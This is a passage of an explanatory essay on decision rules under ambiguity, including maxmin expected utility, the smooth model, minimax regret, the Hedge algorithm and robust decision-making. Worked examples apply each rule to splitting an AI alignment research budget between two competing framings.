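A rule that favors hedging gives all the money to B here because, before the funder spends anything, the chance of a good outcome is only 0.20 if B is correct, compared with 0.50 if A is. Money for B works like insurance because it improves the odds in the worse case. Giving B everything narrows the gap between the two cases from 0.30 to 0.10, while giving A everything widens it to 0.70. An evenly divided grant would hedge less than giving B everything, because the hedge depends on the grant together with the existing odds.

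This is consistent with the uncertainty-aversion axiom, which concerns mixtures of equally good acts. For this funder, all-B is better than all-A because its worst case is 42.5%, compared with 37.5% for all-A, so the axiom does not imply that a mixture beats both.

A split would become attractive if the money could close the gap between the two states. Suppose the whole budget could add 0.60 if B is correct, instead of 0.20. Giving everything to B would then make the B state better than the A state, so the funder would do best to equalize them by giving 30% to A. If no plausible budget could make the bleak framing as safe as the hopeful one, a cautious funder would still favor the bleak one.

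Giving everything to B instead of A protects against a low p, but it gives up a lot to do so. It raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points if p is 0.25, and lowers it by 25 points if p is 0.75. At the best guess of 0.50, it lowers the chance by 10 points. Caution loses much less when returns diminish. At p = 0.50, the 31/69 split then gives a chance about 3 points lower than the best split, 80/20.

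Maxmin expected utility at least responds to whether money can help, which maximin hardly does. If the whole budget could add only 0.01 to the chance of a good outcome when B is correct, a maximin funder would still spend it all on B. A maxmin expected utility funder with the range 0.25 to 0.75 would switch to A, because a quarter of 0.40 is much more than three-quarters of 0.01.

### Judging the difference the money makes

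A funder might instead apply the rule to the gain from spending, shown in the last two columns of the table. The worst prior then depends on the split. If A gets less than one-third of the budget, the worst case is that A is likely, and if A gets more, the worst case is that B is likely. At one-third, where 0.40x = 0.20(1 − x), the gain is 13.3 points whatever p is. Every other split gives a smaller gain at one end of the range. Maximin applied to the gain gives the same split.

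With diminishing returns, the gain is the same under both framings when A gets 20% of the money, and this is the maximin split. Under maxmin expected utility, the funder gives A 31%, the same share as when judging outcomes, because the worst prior above 20% is again p = 0.25, and 31% is the best share under that prior.

Maximizing expected value gives the same split whether the funder judges outcomes or the difference their money makes, but under a cautious rule, switching from one to the other can change the split from 0/100 to 33/67. A cautious funder therefore has to decide which of the two to be cautious about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves draws this distinction for work on human extinction. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid such work, because any one contribution is extremely unlikely to change the outcome. But risk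 aversion normally concerns how the world goes, and that kind of risk aversion does not support avoiding the work.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue that being risk-averse about one's own difference can conflict with benevolence. It can lead someone to violate *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, suppose a fair coin will make the world worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One grant adds 1 either way, making the world worth 11 or 1. Another would make the world worth 1.5 on heads and 11.5 on tails. The second grant offers better prospects, because its two equally likely outcomes are 11.5 and 1.5 rather than 11 and 1. A person who is cautious about the difference they make may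 still reject it, because on heads it would leave the world 8.5 worse off than doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues also find that people who choose this way can collectively bring about results that everyone considers worse.

A second difficulty is that measuring a difference requires a baseline. The calculation above used the world with no spending. The online essay *Better difference-making views* objects that difference-making risk aversion privileges a default option and may lead to inaction, and adds that some of its objections extend to ambiguity aversion. The two-framing example illustrates this. Suppose the funder measures differences from last year's split, with straight-line returns. Moving the whole budget from B to A changes the chance of a good outcome by −5 percentage points if p is 0.25 and by +25 if p is 0.75, and smaller moves have proportionally smaller effects. Moving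 money from A to B reverses the signs. Any change could therefore do harm under some prior, while keeping last year's split makes a difference of zero, so the funder keeps that split, whatever it is. With diminishing returns, the funder keeps any split that gives A between 31% and 97% of the budget.

If the funder's aim is for advanced AI to go well, these arguments favour judging outcomes. The 33/67 split protects the funder's record of having helped, but it leaves the world worse off than 0/100 would in the case where the world's prospects are poorest, even though it looks more balanced.

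### Giving some weight to the best case

A person with a set of priors need not look only at the worst one. *Alpha-maximin*, which builds on a criterion proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values:

α × (highest expected value over C) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value over C).

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures optimism. At α = 0 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at α = 1 the funder assumes the most favourable prior. Some writers use α as the weight on the worst case instead, which reverses the scale.

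When the funder judges outcomes in the two-framing example, the lowest value always comes from p = 0.25 and the highest from p = 0.75. The weighted average is then the same as an expected value calculated with

p = 0.25 + 0.50α.

With linear returns, the funder gives everything to B while this figure is below 1/3 and everything to A once it is above 1/3. The figure reaches 1/3 at α = 1/6, where the funder is indifferent among all splits. With diminishing returns, A's share rises smoothly with α, from 31% at α = 0 to 50% at α = 1/6 and 80% at α = 1/2.

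Changing the extra parameter only moves the funder among choices that a Bayesian could also make, so it adds no reason to hedge here. At α = 1/2, the funder makes exactly the same grants as someone with a firm probability of 0.50.

Judging allocations by the difference they make produces almost the same switch. With linear returns, A receives one-third of the money when α is below 1/6 and all of it above that. Even a little optimism removes the hedge because A's potential gain is so much larger.

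### The smooth model

All three rules use only the extremes, of the states or of the set of priors. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every prior and give each one a weight. An act a has the value

E_μ[ φ( E_P[u(a)] ) ].

The inner part is the act's expected utility under one prior P. The function φ transforms this expected utility, and the outer part averages the results over all the priors, using weights μ. The utility function u represents the person's attitude to known risks, μ represents how plausible they find each prior, and the shape of φ represents their attitude to ambiguity.

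If φ is a straight line, the weights and priors combine into a single probability, as with the Bayesian's prior over priors, and the rule is expected value. If φ is concave, rising more and more slowly, the person dislikes expected utility that varies across priors, even if its average stays the same. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different chances that a venture will succeed. The manager may have views about which expert to trust, but be less sure of those views than of a lottery's odds, and so act on them more cautiously.

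Separating μ from φ addresses a weakness in maxmin expected utility. According to Klibanoff and colleagues, the set of priors in that rule generally mixes beliefs with attitudes. If one funder acts on the range 0.25 to 0.75 and another on 0.40 to 0.60, the first may know less or may be more cautious, and an observer cannot tell which from their choices. In the smooth model, two funders can have the same beliefs and differ only in φ.

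A convenient form of φ is φ(z) = −(1/η)e^(−ηz), where η is a constant degree of ambiguity aversion. As η approaches zero, the rule becomes expected value. As η grows without limit, it becomes maxmin expected utility over the priors with positive weight. In the two-framing example, z is the overall chance of a good outcome. With η = 8, a small gain in z counts about 2.2 times as much under a prior where z is 0.1 lower.

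Suppose the funder gives equal weight to p = 0.25 and p = 0.75. The best shares for A are then:

| η | Straight-line, judging outcomes | Straight-line, judging the difference | Diminishing, judging outcomes | Diminishing, judging the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 72% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 48% | 65% |
| 16 | 17% | 67% | 36% | 55% |
| 32 | 0% | 50% | 31% | 45% |
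| no limit | 0% | 33% | 31% | 31% |

Unlike the other rules, the smooth model produces real splits with straight-line returns when the funder judges outcomes and η is between about 4.6 and 32. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, explains the mechanism for an investor. A person with a concave φ chooses as if they maximised expected value after shifting weight towards the priors under which their current choice does worse, by an amount that depends on that choice. In the example, moving money to A widens the gap between the chances at the two priors, so the funder puts more weight on p = 0.25. At η = 8 and an even split, those chances are 40% and 60%, and the prior with the lower chance gets about five times the weight of the other. The average of p is then 1/3, where another dollar does as much good on either framing, so the funder stops at an even split.

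Gollier also shows that ambiguity aversion can increase holdings of the ambiguous asset. In one of his examples, an investor with 2 units of wealth puts 1 unit into an asset whose returns follow one of two distributions. Once η passes a threshold of about 20, the investor buys more, and the holding tends to 4/3 as η grows. The worse distribution is the riskier one, but an ordinary investor would buy more of the asset under it. Gollier had to choose the numbers carefully to get this result, and he gives conditions under which more aversion always reduces the holding. Still, this is a second case, besides the all-B grant, where the cautious choice is counterintuitive.

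The smooth model is hard to use because a funder who could not name one probability for A must now assign weights to many possible probabilities and also choose a value of η. In the straight-line case, the recommended split runs from 100/0 to 0/100 over values of η that would be hard to rule out. It is also unclear what μ should describe. For an urn, each prior corresponds to a possible mix of balls, and someone could open the urn and count them. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from axioms and study the case where the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. The framings do not fit that case well, because either A or B is correct, and no run of repeated trials would show that the "true" probability of A had been 0.25. The weights make more sense as degrees of trust in different experts, as in the manager's case.

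The economist Larry Epstein also criticised the model, presenting thought experiments in 2010 that he took to be paradoxes for it. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply by the model's creators, reanalyses these experiments and concludes that the model handles them naturally and that they also show some of its advantages over maxmin expected utility.

### Keeping the status quo whatever the evidence

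An old complaint against maximin is that it can make evidence useless. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version of this. They consider a policymaker choosing between a new policy and the status quo, with data that only *partially identify* the policy's effect, so even unlimited data might not reveal which option is better. In their main example, the policymaker has noisy estimates of how the policy worked in other countries, and assumes only that similar countries have similar results. A decision rule sets, for each possible set of data, the share of the population that gets the new policy. Maximin keeps the status quo for everyone, whatever the data.

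In any state where the new policy is no better than the status quo, no rule can beat keeping the status quo. So the worst result of any rule is at most the worst result of the status quo among those states. If the status quo does no worse than that in the remaining states, then keeping it regardless of the data achieves the highest possible guarantee. In the example, the status quo is worth zero and the new policy might do harm, so the guarantee is zero. Encouraging results from abroad don't change this, because noise could have produced them even if the policy would be harmful at home.

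The same reasoning applies to a funder who already gives everything to B. The worst state for that split is the one where B is correct, and moving money to A would make the outcome there worse. A maximin funder would therefore not move after any experiment that left B possible. For a funder who gives everything to A, the worst state is also the one where B is correct, but moving money to B would improve the outcome. Under maximin, they should switch to B, again regardless of the evidence. Maximin therefore supports keeping the status quo only if it already favours the bleaker framing. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that where both options could turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every decision rule is maximin, so the criterion gives no guidance.

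Defenders of ambiguity-averse rules reply that the trouble comes from counting every conceivable state, and that the set of priors should include only reasonable ones. Maximin amounts to including the prior p = 0, and by Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. With the range 0.25 to 0.75, evidence can change the allocation. Suppose an experiment gives a result twice as likely if A is correct as if B is. If the funder updates every prior in the set, the range becomes 0.40 to 0.86. Its lower end is now above 1/3, so with straight-line returns and outcomes as the test, a maxmin expected utility funder moves the whole budget from B to A. With diminishing returns, A's share rises from 31% to 64%. However, updating every prior can bring later choices into conflict with earlier plans.

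The reply shows that cautious funders need not ignore evidence, but it depends heavily on what counts as a "reasonable" value of p. If the lowest reasonable value were 0.01, the evidence would have to favour A by about 50 to 1 before the same funder gave it anything under straight-line returns. If the lowest value were 0.35, the funder would give everything to A before seeing any evidence. The funder adopted a set of priors because they could not defend a single number, but now they have to defend the lowest number in the set. That may be easier, since people often find it simpler to rule out extreme probabilities than to pick one in the middle. But researchers who cannot agree on whether p is nearer 0.3 or 0.6 are unlikely to agree on whether 0.30 is too low to be reasonable, and with straight-line returns the whole budget depends on the answer.

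## Minimax regret and learning from successive rounds of funding

A maximin funder gives everything to framing B because the world's prospects are poorer if B is correct. Much of that difference would exist whatever the funder did, and *regret* leaves it out. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given state and what the best option would have yielded there. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret of an act a is

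max over s of [ max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s) ],

where u(a, s) is the value of act a in state s, and b is any act that the decision-maker could have chosen instead. Like maximin, the rule uses no probabilities for the states. The benchmark is the best act on the list, so adding an act can change the choice among the others.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), three years before his book on the axioms that are the usual foundation for expected value. Guggenberger and Huang (2025) note in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* that a growing number of researchers look for minimax-regret rules instead of maximin ones, because maximin so often fails to choose between policies.

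### Two treatments for x-pox

The economist Charles Manski has spent two decades applying minimax regret to public policy. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he illustrates it with an invented disease, x-pox, which infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that one of two treatments works and that taking both is fatal, but they don't know which one works and have no time for a trial.

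Suppose exactly one of two treatments for a fatal disease works, and a health agency doesn't know which. If it gives everyone the same treatment, everyone will live or everyone will die. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half will live. When the treatments are equally likely to work, both plans have the same expected number of survivors, so expected value doesn't favor either. But the plans differ in maximum regret. Under the first, the agency might lose a whole population that it could have saved. Under the second it loses half, and under any uneven division it might lose more than half. The even division is therefore the minimax-regret choice, though Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either plan.

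More often, one treatment is familiar and the other is new. Let W be the value of giving everyone the familiar treatment, the status quo. The value of giving everyone the innovation is unknown but lies between L and U, and W lies somewhere between those bounds, so either treatment could be better. Suppose a share d of the population gets the innovation. If the innovation is as good as it could be, the people left on the status quo miss out, and the regret is (1 − d)(U − W). If it is as bad as it could be, the regret is d(W − L). Raising d lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

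(1 − d)(U − W) = d(W − L), which gives d = (U − W) / (U − L).

The innovation's share of patients grows with its possible advantage over the status quo and shrinks with its possible disadvantage. As long as either treatment could be better, both get some patients. Manski contrasts this with the common practice of keeping the status quo until strong evidence favours the innovation. That practice treats a mistaken change as worse than a mistaken refusal to change, and he sees no intrinsic reason for the asymmetry. A funder who demands proof that a new framing of alignment has merit before giving it any money would need to supply a reason for treating the two mistakes differently.

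In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), Manski gives a more general formula for two options whose values are both uncertain. If M(A) is the most by which A could beat B, and M(B) is the most by which B could beat A, then A's share is

M(A) / [M(A) + M(B)].

For x-pox, both quantities equal the whole population, so each treatment gets half.

### One outcome for everyone

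The agency can count on saving half the community because each patient's survival depends only on that patient's treatment, whereas a catastrophe from misaligned AI might spare nobody. Manski raises the same limit for climate policy. Governments could set different emissions rules for different firms and households, but they could not confine the consequences to the emitters, because carbon emitted anywhere affects the whole planet's climate.

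Humanity is therefore more like a single x-pox patient than like the community. A patient cannot diversify, since she takes one treatment and either lives or dies. The alignment funder is in a somewhat better position, because work on A does not spoil work on B and half a budget still funds some progress. But that progress only raises the chance of a good outcome, and everyone shares the same outcome. With linear returns, an even split in the two-framing example gives a 70% chance of a good outcome if A is correct and a 30% chance if B is.

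The rule still works when there is only one outcome. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose it for climate policy because it lets planners consider several climate models without weighting their forecasts. But the case for it is weaker. Dividing the x-pox patients rules out the death of the whole community, and an agency might give up a lot for that certainty. No division of an alignment budget rules out catastrophe, so the funder has to care about the more abstract goal of keeping the chance of a good outcome close to the best chance available in each state. Manski defends the rule on roughly this ground, arguing that a policy with small maximum regret is nearly optimal whatever the truth is.

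### The split that minimises regret

In the two-framing example, the best split is all-A if A is correct and all-B if B is correct. If A gets a share x of the budget, the regrets are

- 0.40 [1 − r(x)] if A is correct
- 0.20 [1 − r(1 − x)] if B is correct.

The table gives these regrets in percentage points of the chance of a good outcome.

| Share to A | A correct, straight-line | B correct, straight-line | A correct, diminishing | B correct, diminishing |
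|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.64 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2/3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |

With straight-line returns, the two regrets are equal when 0.40(1 − x) = 0.20x, so A gets two-thirds of the money and the largest regret is 13.3 points. With diminishing returns, A gets 64% and the largest regret is 8 points. At the best guess of p = 0.50, these splits lower the chance of a good outcome, compared with maximising expected value, by 3.3 points with straight-line returns and by less than half a point with diminishing returns.

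Under minimax regret, as under expected value, the world's starting prospects do not affect the choice of split, because they are the same whichever split the funder chooses. Unlike maximin, minimax regret therefore gives the same split whether the funder judges outcomes or the difference the money makes, whatever baseline the funder uses to measure that difference.

Maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases. Manski's main example is the case where the best attainable result is the same in every state. This condition fails here, because the best attainable chance is 0.90 if A is correct and 0.40 if B is. If the whole budget could add 0.70 under B instead of 0.20, the best attainable chance would be 0.90 in both states, and with linear returns both rules would give A 36% of the budget.

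Minimax regret gives A two-thirds of the money, the mirror image of the one-third that A gets under maximin when the funder judges the difference made. With straight-line returns, withholding a dollar from the correct framing loses exactly as much as giving it a dollar would gain. The regret of a 67/33 split is therefore the same, in each state, as the gain from a 33/67 split. Maximin equalises the gains from money spent across the two states, so A gets less because each dollar achieves twice as much there. Minimax regret equalises the losses from money withheld, and A gets more because each missing dollar loses twice as much. The symmetry fails with diminishing returns, where maximin gives A 20% and minimax regret gives it 64%, because the dollars a framing receives fund its best projects, while the dollars it goes without would have funded weaker ones.

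All these splits depend on returns that rise gradually with funding. Manski shows that the minimax-regret rule divides the population whenever welfare varies continuously with average results, and all-or-nothing projects violate that kind of condition. Suppose that research on a framing had its full effect with 70% of the budget and no effect with less. Giving A less than 70% would then risk a regret of 40 points, while giving it 70% or more would risk only 20, so the rule would concentrate the money on A.

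A funder with a range of probabilities can instead treat each value of p as a state and measure the *expected regret* of a split against the best split for that p. With straight-line returns, all-A is best if p is 0.75, and all-B would give up 25 points; all-B is best if p is 0.25, and all-A would give up 5 points. If x is A's share of the budget, the largest expected regret is lowest when 0.25(1 − x) equals 0.05x. This gives A 83% of the budget, with a largest expected regret of 4.2 points. With diminishing returns, the same method gives A 75%.

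The difference between 67% and 83% comes entirely from the benchmark. The 67/33 split comes from comparing the funder with someone who knows which framing is correct, and the 83/17 split from comparing them with someone who knows the right odds. If the funder averages the regrets in the table using p and minimises the largest average over the range, the answer with straight-line returns is again two-thirds. Knowing the correct framing seems the easier benchmark to defend, because one framing is correct in the example, while there may be no true value of p.

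### Revising the split as results arrive

Diversifying also produces evidence. Manski imagines x-pox arriving in two waves. If the agency gives each treatment to half of the first-wave patients, half of them survive, and the agency then knows how to save everyone in the second wave.

His *adaptive minimax regret* rule extends this to a series of decisions. In each period, the planner reapplies the formula using what is known by then. His example is a school district where pupils on the ordinary middle-school curriculum complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. A new version of the curriculum adds a preparatory programme in the summer before high school. At first the district knows nothing about the new version's effect, so the average under it could be anywhere from 0 to 4 grades, and the rule assigns it to a share of pupils equal to (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0) = 0.325.

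A year later, 90% of the pupils in the first group have completed a grade. Their final average must be at least 0.9 grades, and it can be at most 3.9 because three years remain. Each year of results narrows the range.

| Years of results | Possible average under the new programme | Share of new pupils who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
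| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

Each group of pupils gets the division that minimises its own maximum regret, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones. The district learns because it is using both programmes. The benefits come late, however, with an average of 58.5% of pupils getting the better programme over all five groups, compared with 41% if the district had to stop after three.

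The district learns so much because each year's results permanently rule out part of the range. Evidence about framings of alignment rarely rules anything out. Suppose an experimental result is twice as likely if B is correct as if A is. Both framings remain possible and the stakes are unchanged, so the calculation over states still gives A two-thirds of the budget, no matter how many such results follow. In this form, minimax regret can be as unresponsive to evidence as maximin.

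Applying the rule to a range of probabilities avoids this. The same result shifts the range from 0.25–0.75 to 0.14–0.60. With linear returns, A's share then falls from 83% to 58%. If the result had favoured A, the whole range would have been above 1/3, and A would have received all the money.

A funder who does not want to use a range can choose a plan before the experiment. Guggenberger and Huang study problems of this type, in which a policymaker decides in advance how to respond to every possible set of data so as to minimise the largest expected regret. Suppose an experiment points to the correct framing two times out of three, whichever framing that is. With straight-line returns, the best plan is to give A all the money if the result favours A and 25% of it if the result favours B. This plan lowers the largest expected regret from 13.3 points to 10.

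One weak experiment therefore helps only modestly. Medical researchers can do far better with large samples. With 300 observations on each of two treatments, the best plan in one of Guggenberger and Huang's examples has an expected success rate at most 0.7 percentage points below that of the better treatment. Alignment funders can't collect a comparable sample, because no one can observe 300 separate arrivals of advanced AI.

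### The Hedge algorithm

To plan in advance, the funder must know how likely each result would be under each framing. The machine-learning algorithm *Hedge* does not need these probabilities. According to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, generalises an earlier method called weighted majority. In the standard description, a learner takes advice from N experts over T rounds and gives each expert a weight. For a funder, the experts would be framings and the weights would be shares of the budget.

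After each round, every framing receives a loss between 0 for the best possible performance and 1 for the worst. The funder then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ × loss),

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number λ, the learning rate, controls how strongly the funder reacts. Money moves gradually towards framings with low losses, and no framing ever falls to exactly zero.

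Regret has a slightly different meaning here. It is the funder's total loss over all the rounds, minus the total loss of the single framing that did best over those rounds. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, gives Freund and Schapire's guarantee. If the framings start with equal weights and λ is √(8 ln N / T), the regret is at most

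√(T ln N / 2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds for every possible sequence of losses, even one that an opponent chose to make the funder look foolish, so it requires no probabilities.

Suppose a funder has four framings and eight annual rounds. The learning rate is then about 1.18. If the losses in the first round are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the shares move from 25% each to about 35%, 24%, 24% and 17%. Over all eight rounds, the regret is at most 2.35, meaning the funder can do worse than someone who backed the best framing from the start by no more than 2.35 times the gap between the best and worst possible scores in a single round.

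| Rounds | Most regret under Hedge, four framings | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 2.35 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 4.71 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 8.33 | 0.08 |

A funder who always splits the money evenly can have a regret of 0.75 a round, if one framing always scores 0 and the other three always score 1. Hedge's bound on regret per round is about a ninth of that over 100 rounds, and between a third and a half of it over eight rounds. For a single round, the bound is higher than the 0.75 that an even split already guarantees.

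*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case growth rate of regret, which is proportional to √(T ln N). Halving the regret per round therefore takes four times as many rounds. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a bound twice as large as the one in the table and leaves a tighter analysis as an exercise.

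The guarantee also assumes that the funder sees a loss for every framing in every round. But a funder mostly sees the results of work that someone has paid for, and a framing with little money may produce too little to score fairly. The benchmark is also weak, because if all four framings are failing, a funder can have almost no regret and still make no progress.

Early losses may also be poor guides to later ones. Suppose one framing does worse than the other three by 0.3 a round for four rounds. Its share falls to about 7.5%. If it then outperforms them by the same margin in every remaining round, it gets back to 25% only at the end of the eighth round. This could happen with research on wrongly learned goals if those goals become dangerous only in more capable systems. Neuteboom examines versions of such algorithms that can discount old results when an expert's performance changes, but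 they still need enough new rounds to detect the change.

### Scoring research by a proxy

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure how much a year's grants lowered the chance of catastrophe. A funder would instead have to score published results, performance on safety tests or reviewers' opinions, and Hedge's guarantee would cover only losses measured that way. Manski discusses similar *surrogate outcomes* in medicine and education, such as judging a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol, or a preschool by test scores in the early grades. Inferring long-term results from these can be very hard, and his school district avoids the problem by waiting for the outcome it cares about.

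Suppose the proxy misstates each framing's true loss by up to 0.1. In the worst case, it makes the funder's own choices look better by 0.1 a round and the best framing look worse by 0.1 a round. Over eight rounds, this raises the bound by 1.6, from 2.35 to 3.95. More rounds reduce the average regret from slow learning, but not the extra 0.2 a round. If the proxy is badly wrong, Hedge will move money towards whichever framing scores best on it, even if another framing has a lower true loss.

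Good proxies may be getting scarcer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. They test what models can do, not how well alignment research is going, but many alignment results also come from testing models, so a funder may have the same difficulty.

### How many rounds remain

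A funder can use what it learns only in rounds held before the outcome is settled. Recent evidence suggests there may be fewer such rounds than funders had expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

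Suppose a funder expected eight annual rounds before AI became too capable for people to correct their mistakes. If progress towards that point is twice as fast as the funder assumed, only four rounds remain, and Hedge's bound rises from 0.29 to 0.42 a round. In the two-framing example, suppose the funder spreads the budget evenly over the rounds, returns are linear, and each round is split 67/33 until research reveals the correct framing after two rounds. With eight rounds, the funder has spent a quarter of the money by then, and the largest regret is 3.3 points. With four rounds, half the money is gone and the largest regret is 6.7 points. The discovery helps less because less money is left to redirect, so the first split matters more.

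METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Across that full range, the funder who expected eight rounds would get between about three and about seven. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The tasks also had clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

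The number of rounds could still rise or fall. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and a slowdown would give funders more time. AI might also speed up alignment experiments, so that funders would learn more from each round. Funders could hold rounds every six months instead of every year, but this would help only if grants could produce results worth scoring in six months.

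## Robust decision-making and choosing what is good enough in every scenario

The rules described so far score every split of the budget and pick the one with the best score. People who plan for floods or droughts often look instead for a plan that works acceptably in most of the futures they can imagine, and they want to know in advance which conditions would make it fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed *Robust Decision-Making* (RDM) around the turn of the millennium as a method for finding such plans. RAND now uses it in planning for water supplies, energy and coastal resilience. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method as aiming at better decisions rather than better predictions.

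Users of robust decision-making usually judge plans by *robust satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough in as many plausible scenarios as possible. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a satisfactory result instead of searching for the best one.

### Testing plans in many simulated futures

RAND's guide to the method lists five steps, which a team repeats as it learns more: framing the decision, evaluating strategies across futures, analysing vulnerabilities, analysing trade-offs, and devising new futures and strategies. An early climate study shows what these steps involve. In it, Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-efficient technology. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) use the study as their main illustration in *Tough enough?*.

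To frame the decision, a team makes four lists. *Levers* are the actions the decision-makers control, which here were a tax, a subsidy, or both. *Uncertainties* are the factors they don't control, such as how strongly energy costs affect economic growth. *Relationships* connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually through a computer model. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy, which then affected their later choices. *Measures* are the standards for judging the results.

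The team then runs each strategy through many futures, where a future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. In the climate study, some values were well known, such as the amount of carbon in the air before industrialisation, but others could lie anywhere in a range. There were far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert scored each strategy in each future by its regret.

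Analysts then look for what separates a strategy's successes from its failures. Robalino and Lempert narrowed their model's many uncertain factors to the five that mattered most. Later studies use "scenario discovery" algorithms, which search the results for a short description of the conditions under which a strategy fails. For example, a water plan might fail when rainfall drops below one level and demand rises above another.

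Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy did better under different probabilities of severe damage from climate change and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about how technologies spread and become cheaper. The tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large, so officials with quite different estimates could support the same policy, as long as none of them thought either probability was small.

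Finally, the team looks for counterexamples among the futures it left out. If it finds any, it revises the strategies or the range of futures and starts again. Robalino and Lempert found none. After this step, people still have to make the decision. The method's developers describe it as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about.

### Info-gap theory and adaptive pathways

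The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents RDM as one of five approaches. Another is *info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. An analyst using this theory starts with a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before each plan's result becomes unacceptable. The analyst then prefers the plan that tolerates the largest error.

In the two-framing example, the funder's best guess for p, the probability that framing A is correct, is 0.50. Suppose returns diminish and the funder wants at least a 50% overall chance of a good outcome. Giving A the whole budget meets this target until p falls to 0.43, and an 80/20 split meets it until p falls to 0.37. A 56/44 split tolerates the largest fall, to just under 0.36, so it is the best choice under info-gap theory, though by a small margin. If the funder wanted a 55% chance instead, the best choice would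 be 74/26, which meets the target until p falls to about 0.46. No split can reach 55% when p is lower than that, so the higher target favors a split suited to a higher p, which gives more money to A.

An *adaptive pathways* plan is a sequence of actions with possible changes of course. Planners decide beforehand which signs to watch, what reading should trigger a change, and what they will do then. An alignment funder might begin at 60/40 and commit to moving to 40/60 if models went on pursuing unintended goals under graders that experts had judged sound. The Hedge algorithm instead shifts a little money after every round, whatever the results mean. A pathway's trigger must come early enough to leave money and time for the new course, but it might come too late if goals become dangerous only in more capable systems.

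### Good enough under both framings

To apply robust satisficing to the two-framing example, the funder has to say what counts as good enough. Suppose returns diminish and the funder requires a chance of a good outcome of at least 0.75 if A is correct and at least 0.30 if B is. If x is A's share of the budget, the requirements are

- 0.50 + 0.40√x ≥ 0.75, so x must be at least 0.39
- 0.20 + 0.20√(1 − x) ≥ 0.30, so x must be at most 0.75.

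Any share for A between 39% and 75% passes. The expected-value split, 80/20, narrowly fails because it gives a 28.9% chance if B is correct. The minimax-regret split, 64/36, passes, with an 82% chance if A is correct and a 32% chance if B is. The maxmin expected utility split, 31/69, fails because it gives a 72.2% chance if A is correct.

These verdicts depend on thresholds that the funder chose, and small changes can reverse them.

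| Required if A is correct | Required if B is correct | Shares for A that pass | 80/20 | 64/36 | 31/69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 25–84% | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 39–84% | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 39–75% | fails | passes | fails |
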